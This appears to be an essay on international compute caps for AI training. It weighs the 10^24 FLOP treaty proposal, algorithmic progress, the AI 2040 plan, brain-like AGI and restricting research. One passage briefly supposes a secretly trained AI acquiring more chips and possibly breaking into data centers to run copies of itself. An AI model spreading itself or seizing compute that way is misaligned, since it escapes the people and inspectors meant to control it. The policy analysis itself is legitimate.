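Anyone with the plans for a model can calculate how much computation its training will take from the model's size and the amount of training text, although nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do before it exists. Inspectors can check the calculated total against the number of chips and how long they ran.

The chips are also expensive, specialized and hard to hide. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design them, and only a few factories can make them. Most of the chips end up in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

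California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training by the developer. Developers must publish information about these models and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't limit the size of training runs.

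A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as technology improves. Bigger budgets and cheaper chips push more models above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. But better algorithms let developers build equally capable models while staying below the threshold.

### A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

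A cap is stricter than a reporting rule. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these rules:

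| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The cap is low because nobody knows how much training a dangerous AI would need. It would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but people could keep using existing models.

Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, and inspectors would monitor how their owners used them. Nobody could legally keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they would take about 1,000 years to repeat the largest published training run, two years to reach the cap and one week to reach the monitoring threshold.

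The rules would have to apply worldwide. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. They acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government is yet worried enough to sign an agreement.

### How long the cap would hold

Suppose it takes 10²⁶ FLOP today to train an AI with some dangerous ability. The cap stops people from building it until better algorithms reduce that figure 100-fold. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, this takes

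*t* = log 100 / log *g*

years. Scher and colleagues use the threefold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues estimated from past language models, which gives 4.2 years. Forethought's estimate for progress with training computation held fixed is a halving every 13 months. A 100-fold fall is 6.64 halvings, so it would take 86 months, or 7.2 years.

| Rate of progress | Years until the ability needs only 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until it needs only 10²² FLOP |
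|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Halving every 13 months | 7.2 | 14.4 |

Neither rate reliably predicts what would happen under a cap. The threefold rate comes from years when training runs grew enormously, and it includes gains that appear only in large runs. The 13-month rate comes almost entirely from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and without that switch a 100-fold fall would take almost 40 years. Another advance of that kind could suddenly make the cap's useful life much shorter.

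A cap would also give companies that couldn't train larger models a strong reason to find methods that work well at 10²⁴ FLOP. They could use existing large models to teach smaller ones. Scher's estimate of about 60-fold a year for catching up with existing models includes this kind of teaching. At that rate, the cap would hold for little more than a year. The FLOP limit alone wouldn't prevent this, so the agreement tries to do so by letting inspectors approve only certain training methods.

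Existing models could also help find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of AI research, governments would need to control how people run it as well as how they train it. They wrote this in 2025, before Anthropic reported that AI was completing about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. An agreement that left today's models running without restrictions would therefore be riskier now than when they proposed it.

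Cheaper chips would make secret violations easier even if algorithms did not improve. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $670,000 in 2025, at the price used by a commenter on Byrnes's post. If performance per dollar kept growing at 49% a year, the same run would cost about $12,000 in 2035.

### If most improvements depend on scale

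In August 2026, Forethought argued that a cap would work better than Scher and colleagues assume. If most past improvements depended on scale, the threefold rate overstates what researchers could achieve without larger training runs. A cap would then last longer, and governments would have less need to ban research.

Forethought thinks the same is probably true of training models to reason by reinforcement learning. A model can learn from reward only if it sometimes succeeds, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured how this gain changes with scale. Forethought also cites some evidence in the other direction, from a paper in which filtering the training text helped small runs but hurt runs that used enough computation. Improvements of that kind would still work under a cap on computing power.

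The other half of Forethought's argument is about governments that let training runs grow while trying to slow down algorithms. Its example is *AI 2040*, a plan published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that also published *AI 2027*. Under the plan, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can inspect, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035, and regulators try to make most AI progress come from this growth.

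Forethought doubts that regulators could hold back algorithmic progress under these conditions, because larger runs make good ideas easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, rather than the 1,000 of a well-built one, and someone would notice. The power law fitted to the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results implies that a millionfold increase in computation would multiply the transformer's advantage by about 100.

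*AI 2040* doesn't propose simply stopping progress because, according to Alexander, who wrote some of it, its authors expect any agreement to break down eventually, as arms control treaties have, and want to use it while it lasts. In their plan, AI systems about as capable as the best human experts spend years on alignment research inside guarded data centers. One commenter on the plan preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve more slowly as a result, and guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. Forethought's argument favors this approach.

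We can't infer much from this about a compact design, which would by definition work in small runs. If someone found such a design, the *AI 2040* plan would also leave the world with far more chips to run it on.

### Tens of thousands of possible developers

Byrnes thinks that once people know how to build brain-like AGI, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train one. In *Foom & Doom 1* he concludes that governments would benefit only marginally from knowing where all the large data centers are and what they are running.

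His estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP is one-fiftieth of the proposed cap. It is twice the monitoring line, so the developers would legally need approval. But they could do the training undetected in two weeks on the 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored. The middle estimate for a human lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP, is exactly at the cap. A design as efficient as the brain could therefore be legal to train if the inspectors approved its method.

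The *AI 2040* plan has the same weakness. Alexander reports that *AI 2040* expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips and estimates that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. But 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 300,000, and Byrnes's design needs about ten H100-equivalents. Alexander acknowledges that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI.

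Limits on chips could help more than Byrnes suggests. If Greenblatt is right that the first useful version will need about 10²⁷ FLOP, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would block it until someone made it 1,000 times more efficient. Even if a small group trained a human-level system in secret, its 16 H100s could run only 16 copies, using the middle estimate of the brain's computing speed, or about twice as many with low-precision arithmetic. The group, or the AI itself, would need many more chips to run millions of copies, and monitoring would make those chips harder to get. This would slow the system's spread, though it might not stop an AI that was good at breaking into data centers.

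Byrnes also thinks campaigns against AI target the wrong people. In his view, progress toward AGI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. When campaigners criticize LLMs, these researchers can agree and present their own work as the safer alternative. He says almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful already describes the work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He considers them sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince their colleagues and regulators too.

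This is one person's impression of a small field, and some of those researchers may be right that their designs would be easier to control. But it shows a problem with measuring danger by training computation, since any method that needs little of it looks safe. Byrnes still thinks it is worth educating people about the risks of non-LLM AI, and expects doing so to delay AGI slightly.

### Restricting the research itself

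Scher and colleagues would restrict research because a cap on computation leaves three problems unsolved:

- At a threefold yearly gain, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to find shrinks by a factor of three each year. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider wrong.
- Some improvements arrive suddenly. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a 7.2-fold gain, about two years of progress at the usual rate, and another such jump might come with little warning.
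- A different paradigm might need far less computation, and the cap wouldn't contain it.

The compact design is an example of the third problem, but the restrictions would at first cover only certain machine-learning research. Governments would extend them to another paradigm if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method will look unimportant until it is nearly finished, the extension would come too late.

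Governments would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. One commenter on *AI 2040* wanted to go further by requiring security clearances for advanced AI research and imposing criminal penalties for sharing it, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear weapons.

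The *AI 2040* plan takes nearly the opposite approach by requiring companies to publish their research. Its authors hope that companies will put less effort into new algorithms if they can't keep them secret. According to another commenter, one of the authors later conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Publication would also give a compact design to everyone at once. Secrecy has a problem too, because the American and Chinese governments would both have the design, and each could run it without the other knowing.

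Enforcement is hardest for research on compact, brain-like designs. Someone can test a toy learning algorithm on a laptop, whereas nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium and large facilities. The estimate of tens of thousands of people covers those who could contribute to today's leading AI systems, but the inventor of a brain-like method might be a neuroscientist or a hobbyist. Byrnes thinks regulation of such work is so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. Even among large companies, regulators would struggle to decide what to ban, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no procedure for doing so. One commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a smoother chatbot, and other companies copying the method before an overworked American agency realized that it had made the model smarter.

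That commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. Halving Ho and colleagues' rate would still be valuable for scaled networks, since it would extend the cap's life from 4.2 years to 8.4. It would do much less against a single discovery that makes the cap irrelevant.

The restrictions would also have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, although they would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The restrictions would also put some alignment research at risk. Byrnes studies how the brain learns to work out how to give a brain-like AI good motives, and a regulator could easily mistake this for work on building one. The commenter who wanted criminal penalties would let Byrnes continue, but a government could not fairly apply a rule based on trusting particular people.

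The most general objection to restricting research is that it limits scientific freedom. An *AI 2040* author replied to the same commenter that limits on what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and companies' safety claims. The author was open to stricter limits if there were enough political support and a way to reduce these harms. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could misuse the power to track researchers. But they argue that superintelligence would be worse for freedom because it could leave ten or fewer people in control. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will persuade few others to restrict a field while its results still look like toys. Restrictions would have the best chance of stopping a compact design at that early stage.
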